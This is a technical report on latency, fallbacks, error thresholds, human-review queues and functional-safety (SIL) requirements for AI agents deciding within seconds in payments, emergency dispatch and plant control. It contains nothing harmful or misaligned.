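# AI Agents in Fraud Screening, Emergency Dispatch and Factory Control: Safety Requirements for Decisions Due Within Seconds

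## Decisions due within seconds in payments, emergency calls and factories

Banks, emergency call centres and factories leave some decisions to software because no person could review them in time. A card payment needs an answer while the customer stands at the till. An ambulance service has to judge how urgent a call is before anyone has seen the patient, and an overheating steam pipe may weaken within minutes. For decades this software followed fixed rules. Banks then added models trained on past payments, and suppliers now also offer AI agents, which use a learned model to choose actions and carry them out through other systems.

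In this report, latency is the time between when information arrives and when the system answers. The deadline is the moment after which an answer no longer helps. Deadlines come from contracts, laws, staffing targets or physics, depending on the sector. The sectors differ even more in what happens after the deadline passes.

### A payment

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. Visa (2024) gives the issuing bank 10 seconds to respond to a purchase in a shop, or 5 seconds in Europe. For a cash machine, the limit is 25 seconds, or 5 in Europe. If the issuer misses the limit, Visa answers in its place, which is called stand-in processing. This takes milliseconds and follows parameters that each issuer has set beforehand, according to *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In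 Processing* in the Nilson Report, a card-industry newsletter. Stand-in processing is an example of a fallback, the action that follows automatically when no acceptable answer arrives in time.

In the United States, Visa also requires issuers to answer within 5 seconds on average over each month. An issuer can meet this requirement even if it regularly fails to answer in time. If it answers 95 of every 100 requests in one second and lets the other five run out to the 10-second limit, its average is about 1.5 seconds, but Visa is deciding one payment in twenty. Engineers therefore prefer to look at the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 of 100 requests get an answer. In this example, it is the full 10 seconds.

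A shop can often retry a declined card payment. The issuer must attach a code giving its reason for the decline, and the shop may retry up to 15 times in 30 days after code 59, "Suspected fraud", but never after the code for a stolen card.

Transfers between bank accounts used to be slower because banks bundled them and submitted the bundles at set times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) changed that for the euro. As soon as an order arrives, the payer's bank must check the conditions and the funds, reserve the money and pass the order on. The payee's bank must then make the money available and confirm it, all within 10 seconds of the order's arrival. Most banks in the euro area have had to offer both sending and receiving of such transfers since October 2025. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier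 state. This legally required fallback is fairly harmless because the payer keeps the money, though a bill may go unpaid.

With a slower transfer, however, a bank can hold the payment while an employee looks into it, whereas the short limit leaves only approval or refusal. According to the regulation's preamble, banks that screened instant transfers against sanctions lists flagged a very high number of them, and the large majority of those flagged had nothing to do with anyone on a list. Staff could not establish this within seconds, so the banks rejected the payments instead of holding them.

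The European Union dealt with this by moving sanctions checks outside the seconds allowed for an instant transfer. Banks now compare their customers with sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening each instant transfer against them. They must also compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises the transfer. Fraud screening is harder to do in advance, because often the only suspicious thing is the payment itself.

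### An emergency call

The best-known deadline in emergency calls is for answering the phone. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), a US professional body, wants centres to answer 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95 percent within 20, according to its announcement *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*. This time runs from the call's arrival at the centre until the caller and call-taker can speak to each other, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*.

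Call centres often miss this standard. Portland answered 48 percent of emergency calls within 20 seconds in 2024, according to the City of Portland's *Emergency Call Answer Time*. In Los Angeles, where the state mandates the 15-second standard, the police received 2.95 million 911 calls that year and answered 2.40 million, according to the City of Los Angeles (2026). England's ambulance services do far better. They handle nearly 10 million calls a year and answer in just over three seconds on average, according to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (2026).

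The next decision is how urgent the case is and what to send. In England, call handlers first ask a few pre-triage questions to identify life-threatening cases, called Category 1. Under NHS England's *AmbSYS specification* (2026), which sets out how services must record their calls, only nationally mandated questions count as pre-triage questions. A Category 5 call normally waits for a clinician to ring back. If no clinician does and an ambulance goes out instead, the specification says the call defaults to Category 3, which is more urgent.

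An earlier British Department of Health rule offers a guide to how long classifying a call may take. For the most critical calls, the response clock started as soon as the call connected. For the next group, it started when the handler had identified the chief complaint or assigned a vehicle, or after 60 seconds if neither had happened. The department accepted this delay of up to a minute so that services could send a vehicle suited to the patient.

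American emergency call centres also have a 60-second limit, but the evidence for it is thin. NFPA Journal (2023) reported an analysis of 1.2 million records in which centres following a standard, such as NFPA 1225 from the National Fire Protection Association, processed 65 percent of calls in under a minute, compared with 27 percent at centres following none. Centres that adopt a standard may also have more staff and better equipment, so the standard itself may not explain the gap. The same issue notes that few centres meet the required times and that no scientific evidence shows the specific limits to be vital. The 60-second limit also differs greatly from the ten-second deadline for a bank transfer, because missing it triggers no automatic action and only means that the caller waits longer.

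### A plant fault

In a factory, a physical process sets the deadline. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, examines a fault at a UK refinery. High-pressure and medium-pressure water sprays cool steam to 230°C before it enters older pipework with a design limit of 280°C. If the high-pressure spray fails, the plant's ordinary control system can respond by opening a valve wider, because the medium-pressure spray has enough capacity to cool the steam alone. If that does not happen, a safety function (a protective action that brings equipment to a safe state) must shut the station down. Engineers grade the required reliability of safety functions in four safety integrity levels.

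Recovering from a needless shutdown can take several shifts because the metal has to cool and warm up slowly, according to the article in the trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025). Gould's design therefore gives the control system time to bring the temperature down first. A timer starts when the steam reaches 280°C, and if the temperature has not fallen back within five minutes, the safety function closes the inlet valve.

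The five-minute delay must fit within the process safety time, which is the time from a fault to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. In a simulation where the control system did nothing, the steam passed 280°C after 44 seconds and the pipe wall reached 280°C after 6 minutes 56 seconds. Subtracting the 44 seconds and the five-minute delay leaves 1 minute 12 seconds for the sensor, the logic and the valve. The PTQ article estimates that they need 15 to 60 seconds in total. If all spray water fails, a second trigger at 400°C acts without delay, with 1 minute 19 seconds available.

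That is tighter than it may seem. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) examines a common rule of thumb that a safety function should use less than half the time between its trigger point and the harm. The margin allows for ageing, since valves stick and sensors foul. Half of 72 seconds is 36, so the refinery's function would break the rule at the slow end of the estimate. Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary and proposes working from expected wear instead, with 2 percent a year as a default for sensors and valves on clean duty. A function that takes 60 seconds when new would then take about 73 after ten years, still slightly more than the 72 available. Gould does leave open a solution, which is to shorten the five-minute delay.

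An operator usually can't step in at these speeds. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the rate of change. One column in their chemical plant has an alarm set at 0.9 bar and a limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by half a bar a minute (a figure chosen here for illustration), the operators would have just under nine minutes. Industry guidance allows a person 20 to 30 minutes to notice a safety alarm, understand it, decide and act. All three faults they simulated left well under 20 minutes, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as protection against them.

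The US federal rules for ships' boilers, in the eCFR's *Oil-fired main boilers*, require the fuel valves to close within 4 seconds of the automatic detection of unsafe conditions, such as the loss of flame at all burners. They also require an interlock, a fixed rule or device that blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds. This interlock keeps the burner from lighting until air has swept through the combustion chamber for at least 15 seconds.

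### Four kinds of system under one name

People call all sorts of software in these settings "AI", and the word covers at least four things that fail in different ways.

Fixed rules are the oldest way to automate these decisions. A European bank customer can set a maximum for instant transfers, and the bank must then refuse any order above it. An engineer can read such a rule and test it at its limits. Developers train a classifier on past payments with known outcomes, and it then scores each new payment, usually in a few milliseconds. A decision model takes a description of the case and a list of options, such as approve, refuse or ask the customer, and returns a probability for each option in one step, without writing out reasoning. A language-model agent can look up the payee's history, write out its reasoning, consult another database and then block the account. Each step takes time,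 and the number of steps varies from case to case, so the agent's latency is hard to bound in advance.

Fixed rules already act alone in all three sectors. For example, a boiler valve closes and a payer's bank restores an account without anyone's approval. Trained models also act alone in payments, where a score can lead directly to a refusal, and Visa has added AI to the stand-in processing that responds for banks that are unavailable. On emergency calls, a person still asks the questions and usually makes the decision. *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026) surveys products meant to reduce call handlers' work, including on non-emergency calls. So far, decision models and language-model agents have mostly given advice or handled tasks where a minute's delay does no harm.

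The refinery design suggests that an agent might take over the control system's job during the five-minute delay. Gould does not count on the control system to help, and the safety function must share no sensor, logic or valve with it, so the pipe would be just as safe as before if the agent did nothing useful. The simulations cover a spray valve that stays where it is and a total loss of water from the start, but not an agent that does harm by waiting three minutes and then closing the valve on an already hot pipe. Someone would have to simulate that case before letting an agent control the valve.

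### The errors, and who bears them

A false positive is an alarm or block when nothing was wrong, as when the sanctions screening stopped innocent transfers. A false negative is a real fraud, emergency or fault that the system missed, such as a cardiac arrest coded as a faint. Ambulance services call this under-triage, which means giving a case a lower urgency than it needs. Over-triage means giving it a higher urgency than it needs.

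The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real frauds, emergencies or faults. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a classifier that catches 90 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest payments will flag 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones in every million. About eleven in twelve of its alarms will therefore be false.

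The bank can shift the balance by moving the threshold, the estimated probability above which the system acts. If it lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, it will refuse a payment scored at 0.8 that it would previously have let through, but it will also refuse more honest payments. This works as intended only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their estimated probabilities imply. If a model gives each of 100 emergency calls a 20 percent chance of involving a cardiac arrest, about 20 of them should turn out to involve one.

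The party that sets the threshold is often not the one harmed by its errors. When a bank refuses an honest payment, the customer goes without and the shop loses a sale. Visa names false declines as a failing of older systems, though it does so while advertising a replacement. The loss from a missed fraud falls on the customer or a bank, depending on the liability rules. In emergency dispatch, under-triage harms the caller, while over-triage harms the next patient, whose ambulance is busy elsewhere and who may never learn why. In a plant, the firm pays for a needless shutdown, but a missed fault can injure nearby workers. A firm that tunes its own system therefore has a lasting incentive to prefer fewer shutdowns, which is a good argument for putting the safety function where the control system cannot alter it.

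The sectors also differ in how soon anyone can find out that a threshold is wrong. A card issuer handles enough payments to count its errors within weeks, or at least those that customers report. A plant's safety function may be needed only once in several years, so a clean record over that time proves very little. What assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, should an AI agent need before it may act within such deadlines? How much more often will it be wrong because it has to decide quickly? Who is accountable for the refused payment, the late ambulance or the burst pipe when nobody had time to intervene?

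## How a deadline changes the rate of error

If an answer misses the deadline, the fallback decides the case. The error rate of the whole system therefore depends on how often answers are late, how often the timely ones are wrong, and how often the fallback is wrong. If m is the share of answers that are late, then:

expected error = (1 − m) × error of timely answers + m × error of the fallback

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models to screen payments (the figures are invented). The fast model always answers in time and is wrong in 8 percent of cases. The slow model is wrong in only 3 percent of the cases it answers in time. When it is late, the bank uses a fallback, perhaps a rule that refuses every payment above a fixed amount, which is wrong in 30 percent of cases. If 5 percent of the slow model's answers are late, the expected error is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30, or about 4.4 percent,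 and the slow model is better. If 30 percent are late, the expected error is 11.1 percent and the fast model is better. The two are equal when about 18.5 percent of the slow model's answers are late, which is the slow model's lead over the fast one (5 points) divided by the gap between the slow model and its fallback (27 points).

Improving the fallback can help more than improving the model. At the break-even point, reducing the fallback's error rate from 30 to 12 percent would lower the total error rate by 3.3 percentage points, while making all of the slow model's timely answers correct would lower it by only 2.4.

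### Hard cases are late more often

The formula is exact, but a developer can easily put the wrong numbers into it. They may measure the model's accuracy with no deadline, its latency separately, and the fallback's error rate across all cases. These measurements give the right result only if the late cases resemble the rest. A model that writes out its reasoning tends to take longest on hard cases, and a crude fallback may do worst on those same cases. If the bank's fallback is wrong in 60 percent of the late cases, the slow model loses its advantage once 8.8 percent of its answers are late.

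Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured this effect on simulated laboratory decisions, where they could calculate the best choice exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided twice whether to accept or reject each of 1,200 samples, once answering directly and once in a mode that let it reason first. The researchers then applied a 2.1-second deadline to the recorded arrival times and replaced every late answer with the fallback, a rejection.

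In the reasoning mode, 45 percent of answers were on time, and 96 percent of those contained no reasoning. Accepting a good sample earned one point and accepting a bad one lost a point. On this scale, the timely answers were worth an average of 0.05 points more than the fallback, and the late ones 0.25 points more. The deadline thus removed most of the benefit of reasoning.

Anyone who multiplied the share of timely answers by the average value of all answers would have expected a gain of 0.073 points per decision. The system actually delivered 0.023. When every answer is valid, as here, the size of this mistake is:

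overestimate = t × (1 − t) × (value of late answers − value of timely answers)

Here t is the share of answers that arrive on time. The mistake is zero when all answers are on time or all are late, and for a given difference in value it is largest when half are late. Comparing only similar cases with each other reduced the expected gain to 0.047, which was still twice the actual gain.

A repeat on 300 new decisions found the overestimate again but did not confirm which mode was better. The fast mode had done better in the first run, but reasoning did slightly better in the second, by a margin that could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast mode already decided well, Barazandeh and colleagues detected neither a benefit from reasoning nor an effect of the deadline. The direction of the error also depends on the fallback. When they rescored Haiku's answers as if a late answer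 meant accepting the sample, the usual calculation understated the advantage of reasoning at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds. A bank or factory therefore can't apply a standard correction. It has to record when each answer arrived and score the action actually carried out, with the fallback it plans to use.

### Why average latency misleads

A good average response time can still include many late answers, as with Visa's monthly average, and the formula shows how many errors they add. With a 5-second deadline, a version of the slow model that always takes 3 seconds is wrong in 3 percent of cases. A version that takes 1 second in 80 percent of cases and 8 seconds in the rest has a lower average, 2.4 seconds, but is wrong in 8.4 percent of cases.

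Slow requests matter more when one decision depends on several systems. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013), an article on Google's large web services, describes servers that usually respond in 10 milliseconds but take a second one time in 100. If each request needs responses from 100 such servers, 63 percent of requests take more than a second, because the chance that all 100 servers are quick is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

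The same arithmetic applies to an agent that consults databases before it blocks an account. Suppose each lookup independently has a 1 percent chance of being slow enough to miss the deadline. The agent is then late in almost 10 percent of cases with ten lookups and in 19 percent with 21, even though every database meets a target of answering 99 percent of requests on time. Being late in 19 percent of cases is enough to make the slow model in the example worse than the fast one.

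Google's engineers reduce such delays by sending a second copy of a request to another server if the first is unusually slow. In one benchmark, 99.9 percent of requests then finished within 74 milliseconds, down from 1,800, with only 2 percent more requests sent. This works because the delay often comes from the server, which may be busy with a background job, rather than from the request. A second copy of a hard question sent to the same reasoning model would probably be slow too.

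For hard questions, it makes more sense to run a fast and a slow mode together and use the fast answer if the slow one is late. Barazandeh and colleagues tried this on recorded answers at five deadlines. On average, the combination scored 0.008 points more per decision than the better single mode, at 1.78 times the cost of reasoning alone. The gain is small, but when the slow mode is late, a bank also gets the fast mode's answer instead of the crude rule's. Its decisions should therefore be no worse than with the fast mode alone, as long as the slow mode's timely answers are at least as good as the fast mode's.

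Latency also rises with load. In another experiment, the same researchers ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each reasoned answer took much longer, and the share that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 percent. With the error rates of the bank's slow model and fallback, that drop would raise the expected error from 8.6 to almost 30 percent. Requests that all arrive at the same instant are a harsh test, but emergency calls do bunch together after a motorway pile-up or in a storm. Latency measured at quiet times is a poor guide to latency during these surges.

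### Choosing the threshold from the costs of error

The calculations so far treat all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let p be the estimated probability that a call is a real emergency, C_FP the cost of a false positive (a needless dispatch) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed emergency). Sending an ambulance has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not sending one has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Sending is cheaper when the second amount is larger, which means when:

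p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed emergency does 50 times as much harm as a needless dispatch, the service should send an ambulance whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. This means sending ambulances to many callers who probably don't need one.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank may likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving an honest payment earns 2 percent of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should not use one threshold for all payments. It should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment if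 it exceeds about 4 percent.

These figures include only the bank's costs. If the bank valued the trouble a refusal causes the customer at $100 instead of $20, the threshold for the $1,000 payment would rise to about 10.5 percent. The formula can't be used to determine how much that trouble should count.

It also requires well-calibrated probabilities. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning software library, developers can use the cost ratio without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. With a threshold of 2 percent, a small error in an estimate can change the decision. Suppose a needless dispatch costs 1 unit and a missed emergency costs 50, and a model assigns a probability of 1 percent to each of 1,000 calls, of which 40 are emergencies. The service sends no ambulances, at a cost of 40 × 50 = 2,000 units. Sending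 an ambulance to every call would have cost 960 units.

Training can distort the probabilities too. Because fraud is rare, a developer may train a model on a set that is half fraud and half honest payments. Elkan shows how to convert the resulting estimates to the real base rate. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the model's estimate of 95 percent corresponds to a real probability of 1.9 percent. The conversion assumes that frauds still look like those in the training data and only their frequency differs, which is doubtful when criminals change their methods.

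For ambulances, the rule also assumes that a spare vehicle is always available. When few are left, sending one may delay help for the next patient, whether or not the present caller is ill. If the expected harm from that delay is 9 units, the threshold rises from 1/51 (about 2 percent) to 10/51 (almost 20 percent). The right threshold may therefore be much higher on a busy Saturday night than at noon.

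### When further computation is worth the delay

Some software can choose how long to work on a case. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt and must classify each one before it reaches the end. A longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects. For such tasks, Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which give an answer whenever they are interrupted and give better answers the longer they run.

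If a procedure returns nothing until it has finished, a system that runs out of time can only fall back on a default reaction. Dean and Boddy considered such procedures satisfactory mainly where the available time varies little and few other events need attention. An agent that writes out its reasoning before giving a decision has the same weakness. A developer can reduce it by making the agent state a provisional decision first and revise it until the deadline.

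Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), argued that delay can be so harmful that a rough method is worth more than a complete analysis. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), turned this into a rule for how long a system should compute. The expected value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the harm from the delay, and the system should act once no further amount of computation has a positive value.

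If a call has an estimated 1 percent probability of being an emergency, then with the costs of 50 and 1 used above, the service would send nobody, at an expected cost of 0.5 units. Suppose a ten-second check would raise the estimate to 10 percent in one case out of ten and lower it to zero in the other nine. The service would then send an ambulance in the first case, at an expected cost of 0.9 units, and none in the others, at no cost. The average cost after the check would be 0.09 units, so the check is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 0.41 units. If the estimate were instead 30 percent and the check could only move it to 20 or 40 percent, the service would send an ambulance either way and the check would be worthless. The system should therefore spend its time on cases where more work could change the decision, even if other cases are more uncertain.

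Horvitz and colleagues applied their rule to a 75-year-old intensive-care patient who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator at once, but using one needlessly could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Their program calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of lung failure, and in a typical case the gap between them halved every 36 seconds. In their tests, the estimate could cross the threshold for treatment well before the calculation was complete.

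The threshold for treatment rises during the wait, because a ventilator helps less the longer the patient has gone without it. If the benefit of treating a real case falls from 50 to 25 units and the harm of a needless treatment stays at 1, the threshold rises from 2 to almost 4 percent. A system that waits for a better estimate of the probability that a case is real may therefore also need that estimate to be higher before treatment is justified.

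*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives this theory a firmer mathematical basis. It proves that the best procedure takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. For the call above, certainty would be worth 0.5 units, so if each step costs 0.05 units, the average is at most ten steps. However, the paper also gives an example in which the best procedure can take arbitrarily many steps, although long runs become very unlikely. Even a system that follows the best procedure may therefore miss a deadline unless its designers build the time limit into the problem.

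A simpler rule looks only one step ahead, but it tends to stop too early. If it takes two suspicious lookups to block a payment, the rule assigns no value to the first and never reaches the second. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) found the one-step assumption untenable in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

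Finding the best moment to stop deliberating can itself take too long. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, uses the example of a drone that gravity pulls down while it plans, and concludes that the optimal solution is impractical in general. Horvitz and colleagues suggested doing much of the analysis in advance. For payments, engineers could work out which scores justify an immediate answer and which justify another second or two, and fix a cut-off for everything else.

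### Passing hard cases to a slower model or a person

Many systems let a fast model decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a slower model or a person. The time taken to decide the unclear cases then depends on the queue.

A reviewer who needs three minutes per case on average can clear 20 an hour. If ten cases arrive each hour, the reviewer is free half the time. But cases arrive irregularly and some have to wait, so the average time from arrival to decision is six minutes. If 19 arrive each hour, the average rises to an hour. These figures come from M/M/1, the simplest standard model of a queue, which has one server, random arrivals and random service times. The average time in such a system is 1 / (service rate − arrival rate), according to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare. If cases arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them, the queue grows without limit.

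| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Share taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 0.7% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 61% |

The last column follows from the same model if the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. If a bank holds payments for 30 minutes and then applies its fallback, this column gives m in the formula for expected error. From 15 to 19 cases an hour, the reviewer's workload grows by about a quarter, but the share of late decisions grows more than sevenfold.

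Waits in real queues may be longer than in the table's model. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the wait also depends on how much the reviews vary in length. If most are short but a few are so long that the standard deviation is twice the mean, the wait before a review begins is two and a half times as long as in the table's model. A fast model that removes the easy cases also leaves the reviewer with harder ones. If the average review then takes five minutes instead of three, and ten cases arrive an hour, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review rises from six minutes to 30.

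Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer who wants to keep the whole workflow moving should check fewer of the AI's outputs as the queue grows, and spend less time on those that still need checking. Human review would then be weakest at the busiest times. Putting the most urgent cases first helps those cases, but it adds no capacity and makes others wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), which covers software that reorders medical images for reading, therefore calculates the time gained and lost separately for different patient groups.

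A system should take the expert's queue into account when it decides whether to refer a case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system should refer a case only if the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the total loss from the referral, including the loss from delaying later cases. If an error causes a loss of 50 units and a referral causes a loss of 5 while the queue is short, the system should refer cases in which the model is less than 90 percent likely to be right. If a long queue raises the loss from a referral to 20, the system should refer only cases below 60 percent, and if the queue is full, it can't refer any.

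Such a system also has trouble learning how reliable its model is, because it gets the correct answer only for the cases it refers. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on one type of case, it stops referring that type and never discovers the mistake. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until it has received enough expert answers. They assume that experts are always right. They also assume that waiting does harm at a steady rate, with no hard deadline, which suits customer support better than an ambulance service.

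If a bank transfer is due in ten seconds and a review takes three minutes, even a reviewer with no queue can't finish in time. More staff would shorten the queue but not the review itself. Human review therefore needs a deadline that someone can extend. Some payment laws let banks hold a suspicious transfer, and an ambulance service can send a vehicle at once and recall it if a clinician finds that the caller doesn't need it. In the refinery that Gould studied, the pipe wall reaches its limit about seven minutes after the spray fails, however long the queue is, so people there have to do their reviewing in advance, when they choose the trigger temperatures and the delay.

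## What failure rate is required and how it can be shown

Process engineers call this kind of advance review "functional safety." The international standard IEC 61508 covers it for electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Under both, engineers first identify what can go wrong, then set a limit on how often the protection may fail. Neither standard covers bank payments or ambulance dispatch, but much of the reasoning also applies there.

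### From a hazard to a required failure rate

The work begins with a hazard analysis. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats IEC 61508's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. Engineers list the events that could do harm, such as a burst steam pipe, and estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be. They should then remove the danger through design if they can, add protective devices if they can't, and rely on warnings to users only after that. In Gould's refinery, installing pipework that tolerates hotter steam would remove the danger through design, and the function that closes the inlet valve is a protective device.

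Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the required reliability of such a function depends on the accident rate the firm will tolerate and on the demand rate, meaning how often the function has to act. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the highest acceptable probability of failure per demand. If the refinery's sprays fail once in ten years and the firm tolerates one burst pipe in 5,000 years (both figures are invented), the function may fail in at most one demand out of 500, a probability of 0.002.

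That calculation applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, engineers state the failure rate per hour instead, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The table gives the bands for the four safety integrity levels. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, publishes the same per-demand figures. The last two columns show how much failure-free testing is needed to establish with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below the upper limit of its band.

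| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

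The refinery's function therefore needs SIL 2. Suppose an AI agent runs the ordinary control system and mishandles the sprays once a month. The safety function then has to act twelve times a year, so the hourly figures apply, and the permitted failure rate equals the tolerable accident rate. One burst in 5,000 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which requires SIL 3. The firm would have to buy better protection because its agent controls the plant badly.

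A good agent does much less to relax the safety requirement. Under IEC 61508, a firm cannot claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for an ordinary control system unless it builds that system to the standard too. The refinery would still need a SIL 2 function, however well the agent seems to perform.

The limits apply to the whole chain from sensor to valve. According to Schneider Electric, engineers add up the hourly failure rates of the parts and compare the total with the limit. If a sensor contributes 4 × 10⁻⁷, the logic 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the valve 6 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the function only reaches SIL 1 even though each part meets the limit for SIL 2.

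These calculations work for parts that wear out at random. Software fails because someone made a mistake in its design or specification, and the failure returns whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 calls these systematic failures and deals with them mainly by prescribing how developers should specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. These methods are hard to apply to a learned model, because its behaviour comes more from data than from a specification that a reviewer could check. ISO/IEC also warn that training can emphasise common cases and overlook extreme but critical ones, which are the cases a safety function exists to handle.

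### Fast enough in the worst case

Like the refinery's, every safety function under IEC 61511 has to finish within the process safety time. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* goes through the rule, clause 10.3.2, which amounts to:

detection time + decision time + time to act < process safety time

Carrying out a safety action can take up most of the process safety time. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives the example of a motor that exceeds its speed limit. The protective system cuts the power, but the motor takes time to stop, and IEC 61508 requires it to stop within the process safety time. If that time is ten seconds and the motor needs six to stop, the sensor and software together have four seconds.

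EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of engineering equipment users, states that the function should be quick enough even under worst-case conditions. This is hard for an AI agent to achieve. If the agent's 99th-percentile latency equals its deadline, it answers late on one demand in 100. Late answers count as failures, so lateness alone uses up the entire SIL 2 allowance, leaving none for wrong answers that arrive on time.

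### How long a test has to run

If a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). With a rate of one in a million and a test of three million hours, that chance is about 5 percent. A failure-free test of that length therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. In general:

hours needed ≈ 3 / r

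Three million hours is about 340 years. If the system fails once during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new program and strictly speaking should start the test again. The same applies when a supplier updates the model behind an agent. ISO/IEC also note that models that keep learning in use gradually move away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

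For a function that acts on demand, the same rule gives the number of demands. To show a failure probability below 1 in 100, engineers need about 300 faults that the function handles correctly. They could simulate that many in an afternoon, but the results can support a SIL 1 or SIL 2 claim only if the simulation gets the physics right and the faults occur in the same proportions as in the real plant. For example, testing 300 variations of a stuck valve would show little about how the function handles a failed sensor.

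### Can testing establish very low rates?

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing can't show that aircraft software fails no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, that would take about 340,000 years of testing. They also rejected shortcuts such as having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. The calculated reliability is excellent if the programs fail independently, but showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails.

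In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models trained on much the same data may well fail together even more often. If two models are each wrong in 1 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case in 10,000. If the second model is wrong in a fifth of the cases where the first one is, both are wrong in 1 case in 500.

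Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. Suppose an engineer starts with no firm opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a year without failing. The chance that it will run for another year without failing is only about one half, and the chance that it will run for another ten is about 1 in 11. To be confident of a very low failure rate after a short test, the engineer must have been nearly confident beforehand.

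Most replies accept the arithmetic but look for ways to avoid needing it. One way is to divide the requirement between several layers of protection. The refinery reaches one burst in 5,000 years with sprays that fail once in ten years and a safety function that fails once in 500 demands, and engineers can find evidence for both figures. This works only if the layers fail independently, which they don't always do. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a tank overflowed in 2005 after its gauge stuck and its separate high-level switch also didn't work.

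Another approach is to add up the operating hours of many copies. A thousand identical controllers accumulate three million hours in about four months. That is good evidence for a simple relay that thousands of plants use in the same way, but weaker evidence for an AI agent, because each firm connects it to different equipment and gives it different instructions.

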